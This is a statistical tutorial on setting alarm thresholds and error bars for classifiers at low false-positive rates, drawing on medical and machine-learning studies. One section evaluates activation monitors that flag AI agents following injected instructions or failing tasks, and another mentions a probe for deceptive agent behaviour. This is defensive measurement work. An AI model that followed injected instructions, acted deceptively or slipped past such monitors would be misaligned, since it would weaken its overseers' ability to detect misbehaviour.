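| Threshold | False alarms in the sample | Mean true FPR | 95% range of true FPR | Chance that true FPR exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
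| Highest negative score | 0 | 0.5% | 0.01% to 1.8% | 13% |
| Second-highest | 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% to 2.8% | 40% |
| Third-highest | 2 | 1.5% | 0.3% to 3.6% | 68% |

To keep the average true FPR within the target α, the evaluator sets r to (n0 + 1) × α, rounded down. With 200 negatives and a 1% target, the threshold is the second-highest negative score, and one negative exceeds it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a study of training text that language models have memorised, follows this rule with 5,000 control examples and a target of 0.1%. The threshold is the fifth-highest control score, so four controls exceed it, a sample rate of 0.08%. The paper notes that this sample rate carries no guarantee. Averaged over possible sets of controls, the true FPR is 5/5,001, just under 0.1%, but it would exceed the target for about 44% of sets.

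Bates and colleagues explain why a guarantee on the average FPR may not satisfy the person using the detector. The average is taken over many researchers, each with a different calibration set, but a company with one set must use the threshold that set gives. Bates and colleagues also point out that the true FPR could well be above 1.5% at a nominal 1%, even with 1,600 calibration points. Under the Beta distribution, the chance of this is about 3%.

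Tong and colleagues therefore propose a stricter rule. The developer chooses a limit α and an accepted chance of failure δ, often 5%, and takes the lowest threshold whose chance of exceeding α is at most δ. In terms of the rank r, this means the largest r for which

P(fewer than r successes in n0 trials, each with probability α) ≤ δ

With 200 negatives and a 5% limit, the usual rule allows ten false alarms. The stricter rule allows four, because the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 5% is 2.6% with four and 6.2% with five. In the simulation, at least 95% of the thresholds chosen this way should meet the target, and Tong and colleagues found that they did.

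No threshold chosen from the scores of 200 negatives can reliably keep the true false-positive rate (FPR) within a 1% limit. Even a threshold set at the highest of those scores has a 13% chance of giving a true FPR above 1%.

### The minimum number of negatives

The highest negative score is the strictest threshold the sample can supply. Its true FPR exceeds α only if all n0 negatives fall below the true α threshold, which has probability (1 − α)^n0. For this to be at most δ, the sample needs

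n0 ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, lists the resulting minimums at 95% confidence:

| FPR limit | Minimum negatives |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Lowering the confidence to 90% would reduce the minimum for a 1% limit to 230 negatives, still more than the running example has. The 299 negatives are also enough only if none of them triggers a false alarm. Allowing one false alarm raises the minimum to 473, and allowing two, as in the running example, raises it to 628. Deng traces the idea to a 1941 paper by Samuel Wilks on setting tolerance limits.

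Deng applied the rule to photographs of manufactured parts, where a negative is a part without defects. The 150 calibration negatives were too few to support a 1% limit at 95% confidence, so Deng chose a 10% limit, which put the threshold at the ninth-highest score. The Beta distribution predicts an average true FPR of 6.0% for this rank. Deng measured the FPR on fresh negatives for each combination of three detectors and three types of image, using three random splits of the data per combination. The nine averages ranged from 4.8% to 6.8%.

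In a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, five of six thresholds gave an FPR between 4.8% and 9.2% on 786 fresh negatives, but the sixth gave 12.3%. The rule allows such a failure with about 3% of calibration sets, so the chance of at least one in six independent attempts is about 17%, and a single failure is no evidence against the rule. But a developer who drew that calibration set could not have known that the threshold had failed until it produced too many false alarms on new data.

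The proof assumes that the test negatives are independent and come from the same source as future ones, which is often untrue in practice. It doesn't require continuous scores. If several negatives tie at the threshold, the classifier flags none of them, so the true FPR can only be lower than the formula suggests. Deng gives a short proof of this. The guarantee no longer holds if the system also flags scores equal to the threshold.

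Developers can avoid the minimum sample size by assuming a shape for the score distribution. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, discuss a lung-cancer dataset in which the group whose error rate needs a 5% limit has only 31 patients, about half the required 59. They estimate the threshold from a normal model, which uses every observation. In the running example, where the scores are normal, an evaluator could estimate the mean and standard deviation from the 200 negatives and set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The true FPR would then fall between about 0.5% and 2.0% in 95% of draws, compared with 0.3% to 3.6%.

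The improvement depends entirely on the assumption that the scores are normally distributed. Among 200 benign examples, a safety classifier's highest scores may come from, say, three odd prompts that resemble attacks. A normal curve fitted to the other 197 could badly underestimate how common such prompts are, and there would be too few scores in the tail to detect the error.

### Four activation monitors

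In October 2026, Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud applied the rank rule to monitors that read a language model's activations. Gao's audit, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined whether a monitor that ranks examples well can support a reliable alarm.

The audit covers four settings with different targets:

- Models Under Pressure contains user inputs, and the monitor has to recognise those where the stakes are high.
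- In the LASR setting, the monitor predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request before it has written anything.
- AgentDojo tests agents that use tools. An attacker hides an instruction in a tool's output, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out.
- ST-WebAgentBench has an agent work in a web application for managing customer records, and the monitor predicts whether the task will fail.

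Gao fitted each monitor on one part of the data, chose thresholds on a second and tested them on a third. The limits on the false-positive rate were 5% and 10%, at 95% confidence. The next table compares how many false alarms a simple percentage and the rank rule allow in the calibration set.

| Setting | Independent calibration negatives | 5% limit: simple percentage | 5% limit: rank rule | 10% limit: simple percentage | 10% limit: rank rule |
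|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| LASR | 372 | 18 | 11 | 37 | 27 |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 1 | No valid threshold | 2 | No valid threshold |

The rule is stricter when there are fewer negatives. On LASR it allows about three-fifths of the false alarms that a simple 5% limit would allow, but on AgentDojo only one-fifth. At a 1% limit, LASR could use only its highest negative score as the threshold, and the other three calibration sets would have no valid threshold.

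ST-WebAgentBench has 23 negatives because Gao counted independent task templates rather than individual browser actions, of which the test set alone had thousands. A 10% limit requires at least 29 negatives, so the policy abstained even though the monitor had an AUROC of 0.874. It set an infinite threshold and never raised an alarm. Gao reported this as an abstention because an FPR of 0% would have made a lack of data look like a success.

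In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) built the same safeguard into an algorithm that decides when to stop an AI agent whose task is going wrong. The algorithm returns an infinite threshold if there are too few successful tasks for calibration. *E-valuator* advises users to check the minimum sample size when choosing the limit and the confidence level.

Abstaining is a strict response to a shortage of six templates. With 23 negatives, setting the threshold at the highest score would keep the true FPR under 10% in 91% of calibration sets, so a developer willing to accept 90% confidence could have used that threshold. Deciding the confidence level before seeing the data matters, because a level that developers relax whenever the sample is too small no longer limits anything.

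A valid threshold does not show that a monitor is useful, because the rank rule uses only negatives. With 59 negatives, it can certify a 5% limit even for a classifier that catches nothing. On AgentDojo, the main activation monitor raised no false alarms on 75 test negatives at the 5% threshold (Clopper–Pearson interval 0 to 4.8%), but it caught only 2 of 38 positives. The certificate also does not apply if the test data come from a different source than the negatives used to set the threshold. At the 10% threshold, the same monitor raised 14 false alarms on the 75 negatives, and the interval of 10.6% to 29.3% lies entirely above 10%.

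### Inflated detection rates from cut-offs chosen on the test data

*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) measures what happens when a study picks a cut-off and estimates accuracy on the same people. The tool is a nine-question survey that doctors use to screen for depression. The paper cites a review of 172 depression-screening studies, in which the median study had 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. Three-quarters of the studies found a best cut-off that differed from the standard one, and 40% of those recommended the new cut-off for their population.

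Levis and colleagues combined data from 100 studies, with 44,503 participants and 4,541 cases of major depression, and treated them as a complete population. The best cut-off in this population was a score of 8 or higher, which had a sensitivity, or TPR, of 80.4%. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes. In each sample, they chose the cut-off that maximised the Youden index, which is the TPR minus the FPR, and compared its TPR in that sample with the population figure of 80.4%.

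| Participants | Average inflation, cut-off chosen on the sample | Average difference, cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | +4.9 points | +0.2 points |
| 500 | +2.2 points | +0.1 points |
| 1,000 | +1.8 points | −0.1 points |

The chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 participants, and only 17% of those samples gave a cut-off of 8. In samples of 1,000, the cut-offs still ranged from 5 to 11. All the samples came from the same population, so chance alone produced differences that a researcher might have attributed to the patients. Fixing the cut-off in advance removed nearly all of the average error, even with 100 participants, although individual samples still varied.

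The size of the inflation doesn't carry over directly to the TPR at 1% FPR. Maximising the Youden index uses the scores of both groups, so it favours cut-offs where the sampled cases happen to score well. The 1% rule sets the threshold from the negatives alone, so positives that happen to score high can't influence it. The rule still inflates the TPR because its threshold has a true FPR of 1.5% on average in the running example, so the TPR reported at 1% FPR is usually one the classifier achieves at a higher FPR.

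## The error in the true-positive rate, and error bars for it

In the running example, the threshold is too low on average, which raises the reported TPR by about four percentage points. The variation from one sample to the next is larger. The classifier's true TPR at 1% FPR is 50%, but an evaluator who drew another 200 negatives and 100 positives could easily report 40% or 65%.

### Error from the positives and from the threshold

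The sampled positives may happen to score high or low, and the threshold chosen from the negatives may have a true FPR other than 1%. In large samples, the variance of the reported TPR is the sum of these two effects:

Variance = R(1 − R)/n1 + R′(t)² × t(1 − t)/n0

Here t is the FPR, R is the true TPR at that FPR, and R′(t) is the slope of the population ROC curve at t. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity* (Zhou and Qin, 2003) derives the formula from a 1987 proposal by Linnet.

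R(1 − R)/n1 is the ordinary variance of a proportion. If the evaluator knew exactly which threshold gave a true FPR of 1%, each positive would have a probability R of scoring above it, and this variance would be the only source of error. With 100 positives and a TPR of 50%, the standard error would be 5 percentage points.

The rest of the formula accounts for error in the threshold. With 200 negatives, the true FPR of the chosen threshold typically differs from 1% by √(0.01 × 0.99/200), or 0.7 percentage points. Multiplying this by the slope of the ROC curve gives the resulting error in the TPR. The slope is 15 at an FPR of 1%, so an error of 0.7 points in the FPR produces an error of about 10.5 points in the TPR.

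The slope is so steep because it equals the density of positive scores at the threshold divided by the density of negative scores. A threshold of 2.33 is at the peak of the positives and far out in the tail of the negatives. Further along the curve, the two densities are closer:

| FPR | True TPR | Slope | Standard error from positives | Standard error from threshold | Total standard error | Share of variance from threshold |
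|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 15.0 | 5.0 points | 10.5 points | 11.7 points | 82% |
| 5% | 75% | 3.1 | 4.3 points | 4.7 points | 6.4 points | 55% |
| 10% | 85% | 1.3 | 3.6 points | 2.8 points | 4.5 points | 38% |

At 1% FPR, the negatives cause four-fifths of the variance. Labelling another 100 positives would reduce the standard error from 11.7 points to 11.1, while labelling another 100 negatives would reduce it to 9.9.

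Both errors are small with tens of thousands of examples. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could tell which scans its image generator had been trained on. It measured a TPR of 3.54% at 1% FPR on 43,828 matched pairs of scans, with a 95% interval of 3.12% to 3.95%.

### When only two negatives exceed the threshold

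The variance formula assumes that the error in the threshold is small and symmetrical, and that the ROC curve is nearly straight over the range of that error. Neither assumption holds in the running example. The true FPR of the chosen threshold follows the Beta distribution described earlier, which has a mean of 1.5% and a long upper tail. The slope of the ROC curve falls from 27 at an FPR of 0.5% to 15 at 1% and 8 at 2%.

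The formula can be checked without a simulation because the score distributions are known. For each possible true FPR, the population curve gives the true TPR, and the number of the 100 positives that score above the threshold follows a binomial distribution with that probability. Averaging over the Beta distribution of the true FPR gives a mean reported TPR of 53.8% and a standard deviation of 10.4 points. About 95% of evaluations would report a TPR between 32% and 73%. The formula's 11.7 points is therefore a reasonable estimate of the size of the error, but it leaves out the upward bias.

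An evaluator with real data has to estimate the slope from the same few negatives, which is harder. In the draw used earlier, going from one false alarm to two raises the number of positives caught from 39 to 52, a slope of 26. Going from three to four raises it from 60 to 64, a slope of 8. With these slopes, the formula gives standard errors of 19 and 7.5 points. Zhou and Qin warn that poor density estimates can badly affect intervals based on this formula.

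### Binomial intervals

The usual error bar on a TPR treats it as a simple proportion and ignores the error in the threshold. For 52 positives caught out of 100, the Wilson interval, a standard binomial method, runs from 42% to 62%.

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Its coverage is the percentage of samples in which it actually does. In the running example, the Wilson interval contains the true TPR of 50% in only about 59% of samples.

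But the same interval, 42% to 62%, is valid for the share of fresh positives that a threshold of 2.27 will catch, which the developer may want to know if they plan to deploy that threshold. The positives played no part in choosing it, so the number scoring above it is binomial and the interval has roughly its stated coverage. The developer can report the interval as one for the TPR at a score of 2.27, alongside an interval for the true FPR at that score. It is misleading only if it is labeled "at 1% FPR" as though the threshold's true FPR were exactly 1%.

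The interval would not be valid if the evaluator had also used the positives to choose the threshold. *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, a paper on antibody tests, notes that exact binomial intervals need an independent dataset for setting the threshold. The paper had only one dataset, so it considered only thresholds a whole number of standard deviations above the mean of the negative controls. This left less room to fit the threshold to the sample, and the paper describes the resulting intervals as approximate.

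### Normal-approximation intervals

Many evaluators use a simpler formula, the observed proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent observations are roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well the formula works for small evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, then simulated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions.

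Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the data, also contained it too rarely. Wilson intervals did well, and so did Bayesian intervals with a prior that gives equal probability to every success rate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either over the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which they consider wider than necessary.

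The normal formula fails most visibly near 0% and 100%. The false-claims probe in *AgentDecept* caught 37 of 37 deceptive tasks at a 5% FPR. The formula gives a standard error of zero, so its interval has zero width, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%.

For a TPR at 1% FPR, though, ignoring the error in the threshold lowers the interval's coverage much more than using the normal formula instead of Wilson's. Ignoring it lowers coverage by about 36 percentage points in the running example, while the normal approximation lowered coverage by a few points in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with 100 examples.

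### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates sampling error by treating the sample as if it were the population. The evaluator draws a new dataset of the same size from the original examples, with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. They then recalculate the TPR, repeat both steps thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

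The interval depends on whether the evaluator chooses the threshold again in each resample. With the threshold fixed at 2.27, only the positives affect the interval, which is again about 42% to 62%. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (2026) describes a similar mistake in a method that estimates a transformation of the scores before fitting the ROC curve. Keeping that transformation fixed across resamples could make coverage substantially too low.

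Choosing the threshold again means taking the third-highest negative score in each resample. These are the results for the draw used earlier:

| Threshold in the resample | Share of resamples | Original positives above it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.84 | 8% | 30 |
| 2.61 | 24% | 39 |
| 2.27 | 26% | 52 |
| 2.09 | 19% | 60 |
| 1.98 | 11% | 64 |
| Below 1.98 | 12% | 65 or more |

If the lower-ranked scores fall about where the population model predicts, resampling the positives as well gives a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 74%. That interval is more than twice as wide as the Wilson interval and much closer to the real uncertainty.

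However, no resample can contain a negative that scores above 2.84, the highest in the original sample, although a fresh sample could. The bootstrap also reuses the same few scores, since any given example appears in about 63% of resamples. *Three Distributions in the Extended Occupancy Problem* (2022) gives the same figure. With fewer than 100 negatives, the 1% threshold is the highest negative score, so about 63% of resamples have exactly the same threshold as the original data.

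*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) warns that the ordinary bootstrap tends to work poorly for quantiles in small samples, because they depend on only a few observations. It "fails altogether" for the maximum. The bootstrap can work for a threshold in the tail if enough observations lie beyond that threshold. *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index* (2020) proves that it works when the number of observations beyond the threshold keeps growing with the sample, even as their share of the sample shrinks towards zero.

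In *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis*, Dowd, Blette and colleagues (2024) compared the coverage of two intervals at low FPRs, the Wilson interval and a bootstrap interval that chose the threshold again for each resample. They used 1,000 simulated datasets and 3,000 resamples of each. The scores were normal with equal spread, as in the running example, but the two groups were closer together and had either 30 or 60 examples each.

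| Negatives | FPR | True TPR | Average reported TPR | Wilson coverage | Bootstrap coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.27% | 10% | 31% | 31% | 30% |
| 30 | 2.15% | 30% | 31% | 59% | 84% |
| 30 | 6.7% | 50% | 55% | 73% | 96% |
| 60 | 0.27% | 10% | 22% | 37% | 40% |
| 60 | 2.15% | 30% | 33% | 60% | 91% |
| 60 | 6.7% | 50% | 52% | 72% | 96% |
| 60 | 41.4% | 90% | 89% | 89% | 98% |

The row with 30 negatives and an FPR of 6.7% is closest to the running example. In that row, two negatives exceed the threshold, the true TPR is 50%, and the reported TPR is five points too high on average. The bootstrap intervals have good coverage there, but they are 59 points wide on average.

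Coverage drops sharply at an FPR of 0.27%, where even a set of 60 negatives would produce a false alarm only about one time in six. With 30 negatives, the average reported TPR is 31% at both 0.27% and 2.15% FPR, because both thresholds are set at the negative scored as most suspicious. An evaluator who reported the TPR at 0.1% FPR using 200 negatives would have a similar problem, because the expected number of false alarms is only 0.2. Choosing the threshold again in each resample can't fix this shortage of false alarms.

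### Intervals designed for a fixed false-positive rate

Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, under the name of sensitivity at a fixed specificity. Zhou and Qin tested a bootstrap interval called BCa, which corrects the percentiles for bias and skew and was the best method available at the time. They proposed an alternative, BTII, which works as follows:

1. Resample the positives and negatives separately, and choose the threshold again.
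2. Add about two detections and two misses to the count of positives before calculating the TPR.
3. Repeat at least 200 times, and take the mean of the resampled TPRs plus or minus 1.96 of their standard deviations.

The added counts pull extreme TPRs towards the middle, so the interval is less likely to shrink to almost zero width when the measured TPR is near 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tested a similar adjustment for F1, a score that combines precision and recall. With 30 to 100 examples, a tenth of them positive, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals rarely reached even 90% coverage, and adding small artificial counts improved coverage.

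Here is the coverage that Zhou and Qin found at an FPR of 10%, using normal scores and 5,000 simulated datasets per setting:

| True TPR | Examples in each group | BCa coverage | BTII coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 90% | 94% |
| 90% | 20 | 75% | 94% |
| 95% | 20 | 62% | 78% |
| 80% | 50 | 94% | 95% |
| 90% | 50 | 94% | 97% |
| 95% | 50 | 86% | 96% |

With 20 negatives, a 10% FPR again means two false alarms. BTII still works well with so few, except when the true TPR is very high, a remaining weakness that Zhou and Qin acknowledge. They tested only FPRs of 10% and 20%, so their results support using BTII at 1% only by analogy.

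They also applied both methods to a study of a hand-held skin microscope, with 21 melanoma patients and 51 patients with benign lesions. The estimated TPR at 10% FPR was 71%. The BCa interval ran from 100% to 100%, so it didn't contain the estimate. The BTII interval ran from 29% to 93%.

*A better confidence interval for the sensitivity at a fixed level* (2017) describes BTII as the recommended method at the time and proposes two further intervals. Parakati (2017), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Sensitivity Under Controlled Specificity in Medical Tests*, gives a method that doesn't need resampling. For each possible TPR, the method searches for a threshold such that the share of positives above it is close to that TPR and the share of negatives above it is close to the target FPR. The interval includes the TPR if some threshold passes a chi-squared test of both conditions together.

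In Parakati's simulations, this method's intervals consistently had more than 95% coverage but were much wider than BTII's. A second version, which combines an estimate of the threshold from each group, performed about as well as BTII. Huang, Parakati and colleagues (2023) later developed a related interval and an exact bootstrap, and extended the work to comparisons of two tests.

Parakati's more cautious method gives an interval of 0% to 70% for the running example's draw. The lower limit is zero because a threshold above 2.84 flags none of the 200 negatives, and zero false alarms in 200 is consistent with a true FPR of 1%. The true 1% threshold could therefore be high enough to miss every positive.

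This is a limitation of the data. Suppose that just over 1% of benign prompts outscored every positive. The true TPR at 1% FPR would be 0%, because any threshold low enough to catch a positive would also flag all those prompts. Yet about 13% of samples of 200 benign prompts would contain none of them, and would look like samples from a population without such prompts. A method that guaranteed 95% coverage for every score distribution would have to allow for this possibility, so its lower limit would usually be zero. The chance of missing all such prompts falls below 5% only at about 299 benign prompts, Deng's minimum for a 1% limit.

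BTII and the bootstrap avoid this result by assuming, in effect, that scores above the highest observed negative follow the pattern of the observed scores. Their published coverage comes from simulations with smooth distributions, where this assumption holds.

Stronger assumptions give narrower intervals. *A smooth ROC curve estimator based on log-concave density estimates* (2011) assumes that each group's scores have a single peak and tails that are not too heavy. Its intervals had almost the same coverage as BTII's at FPRs up to 70% and were generally narrower. Fitting normal distributions to both groups in the running example would reduce the standard error of the TPR at 1% FPR from 11.7 to 6.7 points. But Dowd and colleagues found that intervals from a fitted normal model had too little coverage at the ends of the ROC curve, even when the scores were normal.

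A small sample can still show that a classifier is better than chance. *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) proposes a test of this for privacy attacks, which holds the number of false positives fixed and calculates how likely random guessing would be to find at least as many true positives. By the same reasoning, random scores in the running example would place five or more positives above the third-highest negative about 4% of the time. The classifier caught 52, which is very strong evidence that it is better than chance, even though its TPR could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

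### Comparing two classifiers

Suppose a researcher compares a new probe with an old one, and each TPR has a standard error of 11.7 points. If they used a separate sample for each probe, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 11.7, or 16.5 points. The new probe's measured TPR would have to be about 32 points higher before a 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

Testing both probes on the same examples usually helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general because they give more statistical power for free. The variance of the difference between A and B is

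Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive if the same examples tend to raise or lower both results. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on individual questions in popular benchmarks. The standard error of the difference would be 11.7 points if the errors in the two TPRs had a correlation of 0.5, and 9.0 points if the correlation were 0.7. The accompanying paper, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), recommends publishing the pairwise differences, their standard errors and the correlations.

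The correlation could be higher or lower for a TPR at 1% FPR, because much of the error comes from the few highest-scoring negatives. Two probes trained on the same data may give their highest benign scores to the same odd prompts. Removing one of those prompts would then lower both thresholds, and much of the error would cancel in the difference between the two TPRs. A probe and a language-model judge may give their highest benign scores to entirely different prompts, in which case pairing would help much less.

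To include all of this in a bootstrap, the researcher resamples whole examples, keeping the two classifiers' scores for each example together. For each resample, they choose a new threshold for each classifier, calculate both TPRs and record the difference. Resampling the two sets of scores separately would lose the pairing.

Counting the positives on which the classifiers disagree is also useful, because for a given difference in TPR, the standard error grows with that count. Suppose that at fixed thresholds the new probe catches 58 of the 100 positives and the old one catches 52. If the new probe catches eight that the old one misses, and the old one catches two that the new one misses, the standard error of the six-point difference is 3.1 points. If the counts are 23 and 17, the difference is still six points, but its standard error is 6.3 points. These standard errors leave out the threshold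 error, so they are minimums when the researcher reports the TPRs "at 1% FPR".

*An Exploratory Pilot Analysis of Paired PD-L1 and Siglec-15 SPR Sensorgrams* (2026), a small study of two cancer markers, had only ten healthy patients, so it set thresholds that allowed zero, one or two false positives and listed which cancer cases each rule gained or lost compared with a single marker. Stating the number of false positives allowed is clearer than quoting a percentage when each healthy patient changes the false-positive rate by ten percentage points. For its overall comparisons, the study resampled patients, keeping each patient's two marker scores together. It warned that the resulting intervals did not account for refitting the rules or for choosing the features in earlier work.

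Small samples are still a problem when comparisons are paired. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons of two models' accuracy, intervals from both the normal approximation and the bootstrap contained the true value far less often than they should have at small sample sizes. They recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two models' results.

### Choosing the best of many probes

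Researchers often train many probes, perhaps one for each layer of a language model, and report the one with the highest TPR. Even if all the probes are equally good, one will look best by chance.

Suppose a researcher tests 20 probes, each with a true TPR of 50% at 1% FPR and a standard error of 11.7 points, and reports the best result. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest measured TPR will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true TPR, because this is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. The researcher will therefore report a TPR of about 72%, which is about 22 points too high. With five probes, the inflation would be about 14 points. With 20 probes at 10% FPR, where the standard error is 4.5 points, it would be about 8 points.

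In practice the errors are correlated, because researchers usually test all the probes on the same examples. An unusually easy set of positives raises every probe's TPR, without favoring any of them. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For 20 probes at 1% FPR, the inflation is then about 15 points at ρ = 0.5 and 7 at ρ = 0.9.

The winning probe is also likely to raise more false alarms than expected. Most of the error in the TPR comes from the threshold, so the winner will tend to be a probe whose highest benign scores happened to be low in this sample. With 20 independent errors, the winner's threshold would be low enough to give a true FPR of about 3% instead of the nominal 1%.

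An ordinary interval for the winner is centred too high because it doesn't account for the winner having been chosen from 20 probes. *Correcting for bias in the selection and validation of informative diagnostic tests* makes this point about medical trials that screen several markers and keep the one with the highest sensitivity. The paper compares the Clopper–Pearson interval, which ignores the selection rule, with a method that accounts for it. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (2022) proposes bounds for a similar case, in which a researcher evaluates several trained models on one held-out set and then picks a winner.

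Resampling does not always give reliable error bars either. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) shows that bootstrap intervals for the best result expected from many training runs can have poor coverage, because the observed runs almost never include the best possible result. A threshold set at the highest negative score has the same weakness.

The simplest remedy is to choose the probe on one set of examples and measure it on another. This removes the inflation due to selection, as long as the researcher reports the new result even if another probe would have done better on the second set. The new measurement still has the standard error for its own sample size, which will be larger than before if the researcher split 300 examples to get it.

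## What AUROC measures and how precisely a small sample gives it

In the running example, the TPR at 1% FPR has a standard error of 11.7 percentage points. The true AUROC is 0.95, and its estimate from the same 300 examples has a standard error of only 0.012 to 0.016, depending on the formula.

### How 300 examples make 20,000 comparisons

The AUROC depends on 20,000 comparisons between a positive and a negative, so no single example can change it much. One negative can move it by at most 0.005, and one positive by at most 0.01.

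If the 20,000 comparisons were independent, the standard error would be √(0.95 × 0.05/20,000), or 0.0015. The actual standard error is about eight times as large because the comparisons share examples. For example, a positive that scores 0.5 ranks below about 62 of the 200 negatives, so that one prompt accounts for about 62 incorrect comparisons. If the sample had included an easier prompt instead, most of those comparisons would have been correct. The 20,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 320 independent ones, which is close to the number of examples.

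### Two formulas for the standard error

Hanley and McNeil (1982) derived a standard error that allows for shared examples:

Variance = [A(1 − A) + (n1 − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n0 − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (n1 × n0)

Here A is the AUROC, Q1 is the probability that two random positives both outscore the same random negative, and Q2 is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. If the comparisons were independent, Q1 and Q2 would both equal A², leaving only A(1 − A) in the numerator.

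The AUROC alone doesn't determine Q1 and Q2, so Hanley and McNeil approximated them as A/(2 − A) and 2A²/(1 + A), which are exact if the scores follow exponential distributions. In the running example, these come to 0.905 and 0.926, and the standard error is 0.016.

The other common formula, by DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, needs the individual scores but assumes no particular distribution. Schalk et al. (2022), in *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM*, write it out. The evaluator calculates the share of negatives that each positive outscores, and the share of positives that outscore each negative. The variance of the AUROC is then

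Variance = (variance of the positives' shares)/n1 + (variance of the negatives' shares)/n0

For the running example's distributions, both kinds of share have a variance of 0.0097, so the standard error is √(0.0097/100 + 0.0097/200), or 0.012. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives too large a standard error here because it assumes exponential scores, and these are normal. But the formula uses only the AUROC and the two group sizes, so a reader can apply it to a published result that has no error bar.

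The positives account for two-thirds of this variance. Adding 100 positives would reduce the standard error to 0.0098, while adding 100 negatives would reduce it only to 0.0114. The negatives account for four-fifths of the variance in the TPR at 1% FPR, so adding positives to get a more precise AUROC will make that TPR only slightly more precise.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 0.926 to 0.974. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value less than 95% of the time when the AUROC is high and the sample is small. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, simulated them with 40 examples and a true AUROC of 0.9, and they contained the true value only 89% of the time.

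A better method calculates the interval for log(A/(1 − A)) and converts the ends back, which keeps them between 0 and 1. In the running example, it gives 0.920 to 0.969. Kottas and colleagues found that its coverage was about 95% with 100 or 200 examples, and slightly higher with 40. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) found accurate coverage with as few as 63 examples in total. A few hundred examples are therefore enough for a reliable interval, provided that the AUROC isn't too close to 1.

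The standard error also depends on the AUROC itself. With the same 100 positives and 200 negatives, the standard error is 0.035 for a classifier that scores at random, so a measured AUROC of 0.55 would be consistent with chance.

Small differences in AUROC can correspond to large differences in detection, so the standard errors of the AUROC (0.012) and the TPR (0.117) can't be compared directly. Under the equal-variance model, a change of one standard error in the AUROC corresponds to a change of about 6.6 percentage points in the TPR at 1% FPR, compared with a standard error of 11.7 points when the TPR is measured directly. On that scale the AUROC is less than twice as precise as the TPR, and only if the model fits.

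### Perfect separation and false certainty

If every positive in the sample outscores every negative, the AUROC is 1 and DeLong's variance estimate is zero. Every bootstrap resample is also perfectly separated, so both methods give a confidence interval from 1 to 1, even though the AUROC estimate is still uncertain.

Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026), in *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, faced this problem with a blood test for sepsis that perfectly separated 28 patients from 25 healthy volunteers. The 700 patient-volunteer pairs come from only 53 people, so Kolev and colleagues reject treating the pairs as independent and applying the Wilson formula, which would give an interval of 0.995 to 1.

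Their remedy is to count only pairs that have nobody in common. With 25 volunteers there can be at most 25 such pairs, and these are independent. If the true AUROC were 0.887, all 25 would be ordered correctly 5% of the time, so 0.887 is a one-sided 95% lower limit. The same reasoning gives an upper limit for the FPR when there are no false alarms. Kolev and colleagues report the lower limit with no upper limit, along with the gap between the lowest patient score and the highest volunteer score.

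Perfect separation in the running example would give 100 separate pairs and a lower limit of 0.970. The method is conservative because it discards most of the comparisons. One of the intervals that Kottas and colleagues tested is less conservative. It uses the Wilson formula with the number of examples in place of the number of pairs, and gives a lower limit of 0.932 for the sepsis test and 0.987 for the running example. In their simulations, its coverage was close to 95% at a true AUROC of 0.9, but they did not test values near 1.

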